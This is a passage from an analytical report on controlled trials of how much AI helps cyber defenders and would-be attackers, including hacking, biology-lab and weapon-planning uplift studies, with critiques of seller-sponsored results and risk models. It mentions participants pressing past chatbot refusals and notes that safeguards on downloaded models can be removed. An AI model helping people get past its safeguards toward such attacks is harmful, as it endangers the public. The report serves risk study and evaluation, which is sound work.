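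Hack The Box also reports that the top 5% of AI teams were 4.1 times faster than the top 5% of human teams. In its press release, the company calls this up to 4.1 times "more output" (Hack The Box, 2026), although those AI teams' solve rate was only 1.69 times as high. It also attributes the 16% solve rate to "top" human-only teams, but that figure covers every team that solved at least one challenge. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) repeats the "top" description.

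Leaving out the teams that solved nothing made AI's advantage look smaller. If the solve rate is the average share of challenges each team solved, including those teams would lower the rates to about 20% with AI and 7% without it.

### How a return-on-investment report gets its figure

Microsoft also commissioned the research firm Forrester to estimate the financial return on its security products. The May 2026 study reports a return of 124% over three years. Forrester interviewed 11 decision-makers and surveyed 362 customers, then used their answers to describe an imaginary "composite" company. It estimated that company's benefits in dollars, reduced the figure to allow for risk and for the delay before the benefits arrive, and compared the result with the costs.

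The return is (benefits − costs) / costs. Forrester gives a net benefit of $16.6 million and a return of 124%, which implies costs of about $13.4 million and benefits of about $30 million. If the benefits were a third lower, the return would drop to about 49%, and if they were 55% lower, it would be about zero.

Much therefore depends on estimates that are hard to check. One is that breaches become up to 30% less likely. A company that suffers a breach once a decade would need many decades of its own records to detect that change. Time saved is easier to estimate, but it is worth money only if the company uses it for something valuable or employs fewer people.

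The 124% figure also covers Microsoft's whole range of security products, even though the summary it appears in is about Security Copilot. The detailed evidence on Copilot comes from interviews with two customers whose names Microsoft supplied. One of them, a government organisation, supposedly halved its risk of a security incident, but the summary doesn't show how this was calculated. Forrester discloses Microsoft's role and advises readers to use their own estimates. The 124% figure may help a buyer decide which costs and savings to count, but it doesn't measure uplift.

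### What happened in drug research

Medical researchers have studied sponsorship for much longer. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a systematic review, published by Cochrane, of studies that compared drug and device research by source of funding. It found that manufacturer-sponsored studies had more favourable results and conclusions than studies with other funding. Lisa Bero, the senior author, put the difference at about 30% in *Big pharma funding biases drug trials in favour of a sponsor's product* (Sydney Morning Herald, 2017).

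Sponsored studies favour a drug about 30% more often than independent ones, which doesn't mean they exaggerate its effect by 30%. If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 65 of 100 sponsored ones would. Global Family Doctor's *557 Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 papers compared the size of effects, but the reviewers could not combine them. So even in medicine, there is no standard amount by which to reduce the effect a seller reports.

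Based on six papers, the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results 17% less often than those of other studies did (95% interval 2% to 30%). Companies might also get better results because they pay for trials only when a product already looks promising, but that can't easily explain this mismatch, since a better drug should improve both the results and the conclusions.

Lundh and colleagues found that standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. Those checks cover matters such as random assignment and whether participants know which treatment they are getting. A study can pass them and still ask a question that suits the sponsor.

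### How to check a seller's trial

*Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports the Cochrane reviewers' list of ways sponsors can influence a study, from how researchers frame the question to how they describe the results. Most of these have close parallels in studies of defenders.

| Choice | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Microsoft's Copilot tasks closely matched the product's features | Whether outsiders chose the cases or drew them at random from a real queue |
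| Control group | Dropzone's control group had no AI | Whether the control group had the tools that buyers already use |
| Outcome | Microsoft counted key facts in incident summaries but not false ones | Whether the trial measured missed attacks, false alarms and invented details |
| Exclusions | Hack The Box's 27% and 16% leave out teams that solved nothing | Whether the result holds with everyone included |
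| Headline | Most of Microsoft's 6.5-fold productivity gain comes from emails that analysts skip | Each group's actual scores on every outcome |
| Publication | A company can keep a disappointing trial to itself | Whether the researchers published their plan before collecting data |

These examples don't prove that any company meant to mislead. A product team naturally tests what its product was built to do, and independent researchers also prefer striking results. But a seller gains more from a favourable choice of test or result, and can repeat the headline in its advertising for years.

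Publishing a study's plan in advance makes it harder to pick the best result afterwards. If a company measures 20 unrelated outcomes for a product that has no effect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant improvement. If the company reports only that outcome, readers can't tell that it measured 19 others.

### Why sellers' trials are still useful

Sellers can run trials that outsiders often can't. Bono could test Microsoft's phishing agent before its general release, using emails that Microsoft staff had reported. An outside researcher would need permission for both the early access and the emails. Money may be a smaller obstacle than it seems, since paying all 167 analysts at Bono's published rates would cost about $7,600, plus recruitment and staff time.

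Some sellers also publish findings that don't help their sales. Bono reported that analysts using the agent missed far more of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, and Edelman and colleagues warned that their novice results probably overstated Copilot's benefit. Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025* reports that weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and that every AI team failed the same three of the 36 challenges. The best AI team solved 32 challenges, while the best human team solved them all.

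Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, a later report on a different contest, found that 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agent accounts. The company notes that this does not prove the agents caused the better performance. The same caution applies to NeuroGrid, but the report presents that contest as a more direct test of what AI adds.

Disclosures like these make a seller's full paper worth reading, but the marketing often omits them. Microsoft's Copilot summary sheet, for example, leaves out the slower response task.

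### Do independent studies find less?

All five trials paid for by sellers reported clear gains on at least one main measure. Of the three independent trials, only the reverse-engineering study, which mainly used GPT-4o, found a clear benefit, and only for novices.

We can't tell how much of these differences is due to sponsorship, because the tasks and models differed too. The independent trials were also much smaller, so they were more likely to miss a real benefit. They didn't always find smaller effects, though. In one, novice reverse engineers roughly doubled their points per minute, a larger relative gain than the 35% that Microsoft reported for novices' accuracy with Copilot, although points per minute also reflects speed. For experienced people, Microsoft's 7% gain in accuracy is closer to the independent results than to Dropzone's 22 to 29 points.

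The two Penda Health studies offer a better comparison because both tested the same tool. They had different funders, but both found better clinical notes and no clear benefit to patients. The seller's funding does not seem to have changed the direction of the results in this case.

No security product appears to have had a similar pair of trials. Dropzone's product would be a good one to test first, because its reported gain in accuracy is so large. An outside team could repeat the trial with a random sample of alerts, including harmless ones, and give the control group a free chatbot. This would show how much of the gain remained when analysts had to recognise false alarms and already had some help from AI.

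## What have trials of AI help to attackers found?

Most trials found that AI models from 2023 to 2025 gave would-be attackers little or no measurable help in completing a whole task. AI made a clearer difference when people only had to answer questions on a computer. Some of these results are out of date because AI agents available by April 2026 completed hacking challenges that nearly everyone had failed a few months earlier.

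### Chatbots and three attack chains

In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps less skilled people complete an attack chain, the sequence of steps an attacker must take to reach the goal. The AI Security Institute commissioned the trial from RAND, an American research institute, which ran it from September 2025 to January 2026.

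The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some of whom knew a little about security. They had eight hours to work on three attack chains, which covered computer networks, operating systems and software flaws. Half worked without AI, and the other half used chatbots running OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Across the skill groups, AI generally did not raise the rate of completing a whole chain by a statistically significant amount. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

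An 18-point gain would matter a great deal if real, but a trial this size could easily miss it. If half the participants were novices (about 39 with AI and 39 without), and 30% of those without AI completed the easiest chain, the trial would have had only a 38% chance of detecting an 18-point gain. The 95% interval around such a gain would run from 3 points worse to 39 points better. The difference between novices and technical participants is even less certain, and Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence for it as limited.

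Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both figures exclude participants who didn't finish. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, but slowly, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and the figures would understate the time AI saved everyone else.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. They advise companies to keep fixing known flaws and also prepare for more persistent attackers.

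The chatbots refused at least one request from half of the people who had AI. Of those refused, 40% (about one in five of the whole AI group) needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the uplift from chatbots with safeguards on. Someone using a model without safeguards might have gained more.

### Agents on the same challenges

Four weeks after RAND published the trial, Sperisen and colleagues reported giving the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands and write code by itself. Using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened mainly when a process had hung.

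The re-test changed both the models and the way they were used. In the trial, participants asked a chatbot for advice and had to carry it out themselves, while in the re-test Claude Code did most of the work on its own, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better models.

Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest suggests that agents could already make a difference while RAND's trial was still running. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams. According to Hack The Box, the AI teams' advantage was largest on medium-difficulty challenges, which they solved 3.89 times as often as human-only teams. This is weak evidence, though, because teams chose whether to enter as AI or human-only teams.

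Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out such attacks. Their simple prompts make this plausible, but they ran the agent themselves and did not test it with novices. In Tang and colleagues' study, poor prompts often held contestants back, although prompting should matter less with an agent that needs little guidance. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target system, so the re-test may slightly understate the time and money needed to attack from scratch.

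The trial's main result was out of date before RAND published it in May 2026, because the re-test used models that were already available in April. The control group's scores will stay current for longer, since people working without AI are unlikely to improve much in a few months. Researchers can therefore reuse a good set of human scores and test each new AI system on the same challenges at little cost.

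These challenges can measure progress only until AI agents solve all of them, so they can no longer show whether next year's agents are better. They also included no one trying to stop the attacker. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders who can detect and respond to an attack. Such tests would be more realistic but also more expensive, and the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

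### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

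The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines for the control group. Only four people in that group reported using AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

The participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions on methods. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

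Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

The researchers had expected the tasks to be much easier. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% and 27%, respectively. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

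Hong and colleagues therefore combined the five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. A modest benefit is thus more likely than not and a very large one is unlikely, at least for these AI models and users.

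The clearest difference was in cell culture, which 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group completed. The AI group also finished it about six days sooner. The difference in completion had a p-value of 0.059 on a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement with AI. A two-sided test, which can also detect a lower completion rate with AI, would give a p-value of about 0.1.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Anyone who gives up early in a task also misses every later step, so a lead at the start can carry through to the end.

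Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to explain in text. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and materials to use. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

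### Biology questions on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, found a much larger effect. The researchers gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with their safeguards on. The others could use the internet but no AI.

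Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. On a test of practical virology, for example, the average score rose from 5% to 28%.

Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered most of the study's question sets over two months, so many of the answers were not independent of one another. These participants alternated between working with and without AI, in an order the researchers did not randomize. The other 47 participants could program and usually did one task each, and the researchers randomly assigned whether they had AI.

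The AI models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%.

AI made no clear difference on one virology task, where novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without. This may be because the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper containing the key information, so participants had less need for AI to find or explain it. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result may have other causes.

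Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of people with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, which they treat as evidence that the safeguards barely work. But some of these people may never have received a refusal to get around.

### Why the two biology results differ

The two trials used models of the same generation and compared them with internet access, so neither the models nor the control explains much of the gap between their results. Safeguards can't explain it either, because they were on in the computer study and off in the laboratory study, which should have made the computer study's effect smaller.

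The most likely reason is that a novice can answer a biology question by copying the AI's correct answer without understanding it, but has to do the laboratory work themselves. That means applying the answer by hand, noticing when something has gone wrong and trying again, often over several days.

The participants also differed in experience. Some in the computer study had experience testing language models, while those in the laboratory study had four hours of training. Hong and colleagues suggest that more skilled users might have got more from the models, but laboratory participants who used AI more heavily were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

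Part of the gap comes from how the studies express their results. AI raised accuracy on the computer tasks by about 12 percentage points and success in cell culture by 13.5. The first gain looks much larger as a ratio because it starts from 5% rather than 55%. As odds ratios, the gains are about 4.2 for the computer tasks and 1.8 for cell culture, so a smaller gap remains.

### What AI developers found in their own trials

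AI developers also test whether their models would help someone plan an attack. The largest published example is Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which analysed plans that 527 non-experts wrote for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Experts scored the plans without knowing which involved AI.

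The study had three groups. One had six hours to write a plan with an unreleased AI model, and another had six hours with only internet search. The third also started with internet search, then returned for four hours on a second day to improve their plans with AI. This design was meant to separate help in creating a plan from help in improving one.

Gupta and colleagues counted an uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale's range, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological scenario met this standard. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its content filters, and reports that the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

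The second day's results can't isolate the effect of AI, because participants also had four more hours and a fresh look at their own work. Requiring both kinds of uplift makes a false alarm less likely, but it could miss a model that only helps people write new plans or only helps them improve existing ones.

Experts rated the AI's instructions as expert level or better in 69% of cases in the chemical scenario and 19% in the biological one, but neither scenario met the standard for material uplift. Some people may have found equally useful information through a search engine, and others may not have known how to use good instructions.

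Gupta and colleagues also summarise earlier trials. Models from 2023 and early 2024 produced no statistically significant uplift in trials by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI trial tested 50 biology experts and 50 students, with and without GPT-4, and found at most a mild uplift. In 2025, Anthropic reported uplift ratios of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 on a planning task. Zhang and colleagues say such results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

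These trials suggest that newer models help more, but the trials also differed in their tasks and scoring. Anthropic's planning trials had only eight to ten people in each group, too few to estimate a ratio precisely. Two laboratory trials in the summary had eight and ten participants in total, and neither showed a clear benefit. The summary also warrants some caution, because the paper's table lists the OpenAI trial and Anthropic's 2024 trial as controlled, while its main text says the two companies' assessments had no control groups.

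### An openly available model as the control

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the control group also used an AI model. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Reflection AI wanted to know whether releasing it would help attackers more than another open-weight model, Kimi K3, already could. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten could use only Beam, and the other ten could use only Kimi K3.

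The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group 6.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nine people using Beam and eight using Kimi K3 scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial had no group without AI, but the conclusion is still partly justified because 17 of the 20 people scored zero, so AI can't have raised their scores. But one success could be catastrophic, so the most successful novices matter more than the average one. The trial can't show whether the person who scored 56 would have done as well with a search engine.

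Beam's lower score may also reflect its refusals more than its knowledge. In Reflection AI's other tests, Beam answered slightly more virology questions correctly than Kimi K3 (52.0% against 50.5%) but refused far more of the high-risk biology requests. Anterola, Ball and colleagues point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that people who download a model can remove its safeguards. If someone does this to Beam, it might no longer score lower than Kimi K3.

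### Attacker and defender trials side by side

The table compares the attacker trials above with the main defender trials from earlier sections.

| Trial | Participants | Task and time | Control | AI and safeguards | Sponsor | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attackers** | | | | | | |
| Hacking | 157 novices and technical people | Three attack chains, eight hours | No AI | 2025 chatbots, on | British government | Easiest chain completed: +18 points (novices), +5 (technical); overall uplift mostly not significant |
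| Biology laboratory | 153 novices | Five tasks, eight weeks | Internet | Mid-2025 models, classifiers off | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio | Core tasks completed: 5.2%, against 6.6% without AI |
| Biology on a computer | 57 novices | Questions and programming, up to 13 hours | Internet | Mid-2025 models, on | Scale AI and SecureBio ran it | Accuracy: about 5% → 17% |
| Weapon plans | 527 non-experts | Written plan, six hours, plus four for revision | Internet search | Unreleased model, before added safeguards | Amazon | Material uplift in one of four fields |
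| Virus plan | 20 novices | Written plan, five hours | Kimi K3 | Unreleased 2026 model, not stated | Reflection AI | Mean score: 0.4, against 6.6 with Kimi K3 |
| **Defenders** | | | | | | |
| Incident investigation | 147 professionals | Four tasks on staged attacks | Same software | Late 2023, as sold | Microsoft | Accuracy 7% higher, 23% less time |
| Phishing triage | 167 analysts | 25 emails, under an hour | Same emails | 2025, before general release | Microsoft | Half as many false alarms, same number of attacks caught |
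| Cloud alerts | 148 people | Two alerts, 30–105 minutes each | Standard consoles | 2025, as sold | Dropzone AI | Correct decisions: +22 to 29 points; 45–61% less time |
| Code review | 29 developers | Three reviews, about an hour each | No AI | GPT-4, as sold | Independent | Planted flaws found: 50% with and without AI |
| Reverse engineering | 24 experts, 24 novices | One program with AI, one without | No AI | 2024 models, as sold | Independent | Points per minute: +98% (novices), no clear change (experts) |

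In most attacker trials, novices attempt a long task and researchers count how many succeed. In most defender trials, people with relevant experience do one part of a job and researchers measure their speed or accuracy. The computer-based biology study, which found one of the largest effects, resembles the defender trials in using short, separate questions.

The difference in tasks is a better explanation than the use of novices for why attacker effects look smaller. Novices gained more than professionals in the Copilot and reverse-engineering trials, and the RAND results hint at the same pattern. Testing novices should therefore make AI look more helpful, so it probably doesn't explain the smaller effects.

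### How a single step can show more than a chain

Anterola and colleagues give the standard formula for an attack in which every step has to succeed:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the probability that someone who has completed all the earlier steps completes the next one. If AI helps with most steps but not the hardest, the hardest step still limits how many people finish.

Suppose a chain has five steps. Without AI, people complete each of the first four 60% of the time and the last one 5% of the time. AI raises the success rate on each of the first four to 80% but doesn't change the rate on the last.

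| What the trial measures | Without AI | With AI | Gain | Ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the first four steps | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 1.3 | 79 |
| The whole chain | 0.65% | 2.05% | 1.4 points | 3.2 | about 1,060 |

(The last column gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold.)

The AI is equally helpful in both rows. A trial of one step with 80 people in each group would probably find a clear benefit, while a trial of the whole chain with the same people would probably find none. Yet the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is larger for the whole chain, because small improvements multiply across the steps. A tiny gain in percentage points in an attacker trial can therefore be a threefold increase in successful attacks.

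The laboratory trial shows a similar contrast with real people. The AI group did 13.5 points better at cell culture but 1.4 points worse at completing the three core tasks. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the second is based on only nine successes. Still, the cell culture result alone would have made AI look much more helpful.

AI also helps a defender less overall when it improves only one step in a longer process. Suppose only half of all attacks produce an alert that anyone reads, AI raises the share of those attacks that analysts investigate correctly from 65% to 90%, and the team contains 80% of the attacks it investigates correctly. A trial of the investigation alone would show a gain of 25 percentage points, but the share of all attacks the team stops would rise by only 10 points, from 26% to 36%.

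Measuring speed widens the gap further. A defender trial records a clear benefit if AI lets an analyst reach the same verdict in half the time, but an attacker trial that records only completed attacks shows no benefit if AI helps a novice get twice as far before failing. Hong and colleagues and the RAND researchers partly avoided this problem by also reporting partial progress, and both found more signs of help in those results than in the final success rates.

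Sponsors' interests may add to the difference. A developer about to release a model benefits from finding a small effect, unlike a company selling a security product, and a small trial of a very hard task can easily produce one. But Anthropic and Amazon reported uplift from their own models, and RAND found little clear uplift in a government-funded trial. The choice of task therefore seems to matter more than who funded the trial.

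## Can a defender's saved time and an attacker's success rate share one unit?

A defender's saved time and an attacker's success rate can share a unit because both can change the expected loss, the average harm that attacks cause in a year. But the conversion requires figures that the trials did not collect, such as how quickly real attackers work and what defenders do with the time they save. Published models use expert estimates or assumptions instead, and the most detailed ones leave out defenders' use of AI.

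### Attempts, success and damage

Nobody can subtract minutes saved by an analyst from attack chains completed by a hacker. The standard formula for expected loss gives each of them a place:

expected loss = attempts per year × probability of success × damage per success

If criminals attack a company 100 times a year, succeed 10% of the time and do $50,000 of damage with each success, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. If AI led to 20% more attempts and raised the probability of success from 10% to 12.5%, the loss would rise by half, because proportional changes multiply (1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5). Defenders would have to cut the damage per success by a third to cancel this out.

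| Trial result | Part of the formula | What the trial leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers complete more attack chains | Probability of success | How often defenders would have stopped them |
| Novices persist for longer | Attempts | How many people would start attacking outside a trial |
| Novices complete more laboratory tasks | Probability of success | Success at the remaining steps |
| Analysts catch more phishing emails | Probability of success | How many malicious emails nobody reports |
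| Analysts raise fewer false alarms | None directly | What they do with the time saved |
| Responders finish sooner | Probability of success or damage | How fast the attacker is moving |
| Developers fix more flaws | Probability of success | Whether attackers would have found those flaws |

Recall is the easiest defender result to convert. At the rates in Bono's phishing trial, 21 of every 100 malicious emails that employees report would get through if analysts worked alone, 12 if they worked with a perfect agent, and 30 if they worked with the less accurate one. If nothing else changed, the expected loss from these emails would be 43% lower with the perfect agent and 43% higher with the less accurate one. The differences in recall were uncertain, so these percentages are too. This calculation doesn't include the time that analysts saved.

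### A race between attacker and defender

Saved time reduces the expected loss if it lets defenders stop an intruder who would otherwise have finished. A simple way to model this is as a race that starts when the intruder gets in. The attacker needs A hours on average to do the damage, and the defender needs D hours on average to find the intruder and shut off access. If both times follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of finishing in the next hour never changes, the attacker wins with probability

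D / (A + D)

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for the chance that attackers discover a software flaw before defenders do.

Suppose A is 48 hours and D is 24. The attacker then wins 24/72, or 33%, of the time. If AI shortens the defender's response by 30%, D falls to 16.8 hours and the attacker wins 26% of the time. If AI instead makes the attacker 1.4 times as fast, A falls to about 34 hours and the attacker wins 41% of the time. With both changes, the attacker again wins 33% of the time.

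The 48 and 24 hours are invented. The 30% matches the fall in resolution time that Microsoft linked to Copilot, and the 1.4 is how much faster technical participants finished with AI in the RAND trial. Neither figure measures how much AI speeds up either side in a real break-in.

The exponential distribution is also a strong assumption, because it gives the attacker a fair chance of finishing almost immediately. Real attacks usually take several actions, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that each one is an opportunity for detection. The last column below therefore assumes that each side must complete four steps, each taking an exponentially distributed time, with the same average totals as before.

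| Successful attacks per 100 original intrusions | One step each | Four steps each |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side has AI | 33 | 17 |
| Defender's response 30% shorter | 26 | 8 |
| Attacker 1.4 times as fast | 41 | 31 |
| Both | 33 | 17 |
| Both, with 20% more intrusions | 39 | 20 |

The defender's AI prevents about a fifth of successful attacks in the one-step race and more than half in the four-step race. Even a trial that measured the 30% perfectly would not establish which of these figures applies.

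The effect of a faster response also depends heavily on how fast attackers are. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, and first ran code on a victim's system in under four hours. If intruders needed only four hours on average to do their damage, they would win the one-step race 86% of the time, and cutting defenders' response time by 30% would lower this only to 81%.

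### When saved time doesn't stop attacks

The race assumes that AI shortens the whole response. But investigation might take only six of the defender's 24 hours, with the other 18 spent waiting for an analyst, getting approval and disconnecting machines. Cutting investigation time by 30% would then save 1.8 hours, and the attacker's chance of winning would fall from 33% to 32%, rather than to 26%. The saving could be larger if faster investigation also shortened the wait for an analyst. It could be zero if analysts spent the extra time on reports or the company employed fewer analysts.

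Defenders may also never notice the attack. If they miss a share m of intrusions entirely, the attacker's chance of success becomes

m + (1 − m) × D / (A + D)

With the original times and m at 20%, attackers succeed 47% of the time. A 30% shorter response lowers this to 41%, about the same effect as halving the share of missed intrusions, which lowers it to 40%. But if analysts work faster by checking less, and the share they miss rises from 20% to 28%, the benefit of the shorter response disappears.

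Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, model detection as a chance of missing the attack rather than a delay. In their example, any of three layers of defence can raise the alarm. Together, the layers miss 4.8% of attacks without AI, and 1.6% if AI catches 30% of what each layer would have missed. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but an attacker who can evade one may be more likely to evade the next.

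They also find that having analysts check every alert lowers detection from 98% to 89%, because the analysts in the model wrongly dismiss one real attack in ten. Bono's analysts similarly rejected 12% of the agent's correct flags. But the model's drop in detection assumes that an automatic response stops every attack the software flags, and its detection rates are illustrative rather than measured.

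### Equal help doesn't always cancel out

In the race above, a similar speed-up on each side leaves the odds almost unchanged. Other models give different results, partly because attackers can use only the flaws that defenders haven't already found and fixed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) draws this point from earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find the same share of them independently. If each side finds 10%, attackers find ten flaws, and defenders have already fixed one of those, which leaves nine to exploit. If AI raises both shares to 50%, 25 are left, and at 90%, nine are left again. Equal improvements therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. However, real programs also gain new flaws as their code changes.

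Defenders also have more to do than attackers after finding a flaw. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to model the race to exploit or fix flaws. Defenders have to write a patch, test it, release it and wait for people to install it. Attackers need only a working exploit, and they can study the patch to learn what it fixes. The paper finds that giving both sides a better AI model at the same time doesn't help defenders and can leave them worse off, but giving it to defenders first does help. As an example of early access, it reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

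Cosandal and colleagues add that attackers attract other attackers. In their main model, the number of attackers targeting an unpatched flaw grows at the rate each one attracts others minus the rate at which they finish and leave. The average number of successful exploits stays finite only if this growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare patching capacity.

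An invented example shows how equal help can break this condition. Suppose defenders discover flaws at a rate of 1 a week, each attacker attracts 1.5 others a week, and attackers leave at a rate of 1 a week. Growth is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is below the discovery rate. If AI triples discovery and attraction but doesn't change how quickly attackers leave, the discovery rate rises to 3 and growth rises to 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. The average becomes infinite because a few flaws stay open long enough to attract enormous numbers of attackers. In practice the average would be finite, since the number of real attackers and targets is limited. Cosandal and colleagues also model attackers who gradually lose interest, which prevents this growth.

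### Cheaper attacks bring more attackers

The number of attempted attacks depends on how profitable attacks are, although it is a separate term in the formula for expected loss. Murphy and Stone argue that many poorly defended companies have been safe mainly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. They cite a British government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. If AI does more of the attacker's work, poorly defended companies become worth attacking.

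The cost of a successful attack is a useful alternative unit, calculated by dividing the cost of an attempt by its probability of success. Suppose an attempt costs $500 and succeeds 1% of the time, so each success costs $50,000. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $100, a success costs $10,000. If defenders then use AI to halve the attacker's chance of success, the figure rises to $20,000, still much less than the original $50,000. A criminal who expects to make $30,000 from attacking a small company would have lost money before but can now make a profit.

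In this example, the defenders' AI works as well as it might in a trial, but the company still faces more attacks. The 20% rise in intrusions in the race example could therefore be a large underestimate for some companies. But cost per success doesn't measure the harm to the victim, and it's a poor predictor of what attackers will do if they aren't interested in money.

### Breaches per year and time undetected

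A manager may care more about the probability of at least one breach in a year. If attacks succeed independently, this is

1 − e^(−attempts × probability of success)

A company that faces three intrusions a year, each with a 33% chance of success, has a 63% chance of at least one breach. If both sides use AI in the one-step race and there are 20% more intrusions, this rises to 69%. This measure suits a small company that might not survive a single breach. It's less useful for a large organisation that already expects several breaches, because its chance of at least one is close to 100% with or without AI.

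Another option is to add up the time all intruders spend undetected. Five intruders who each go unnoticed for four days would count as 20 intruder-days. This total is closer to what defender trials measure, but it could hide most of the attackers' gain. If AI lets an intruder do a week's damage in a day, halving the time undetected from four days to two would look like an improvement even though the damage had more than tripled.

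A contest between attackers and defenders also needs a definition of success. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents attacked their opponents while protecting identical systems of their own. The paper finds no significant advantage for either role when a successful defence means patching a system without breaking it, or doing that and also keeping the enemy out. Counting successful attacks and defences avoids having to convert minutes into risk, but a patch and a break-in may not have equal value.

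### Average damage and rare disasters

In an expected-loss calculation, a rare disaster counts as much as many small losses that add up to the same amount. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 successful attacks cost $10,000 each and one costs $100 million. The average is about $110,000, and the disaster accounts for 91% of the total. An AI that cut the cost of every ordinary attack by 30% would reduce the total by less than 3%, and the total could rise if the AI also made the disaster slightly more likely.

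A trial built from ordinary incidents can't detect such a change. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that people find it hard to estimate extreme losses intuitively, and they recommend modelling these losses separately. They also suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount.

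### What a day is worth in an outbreak

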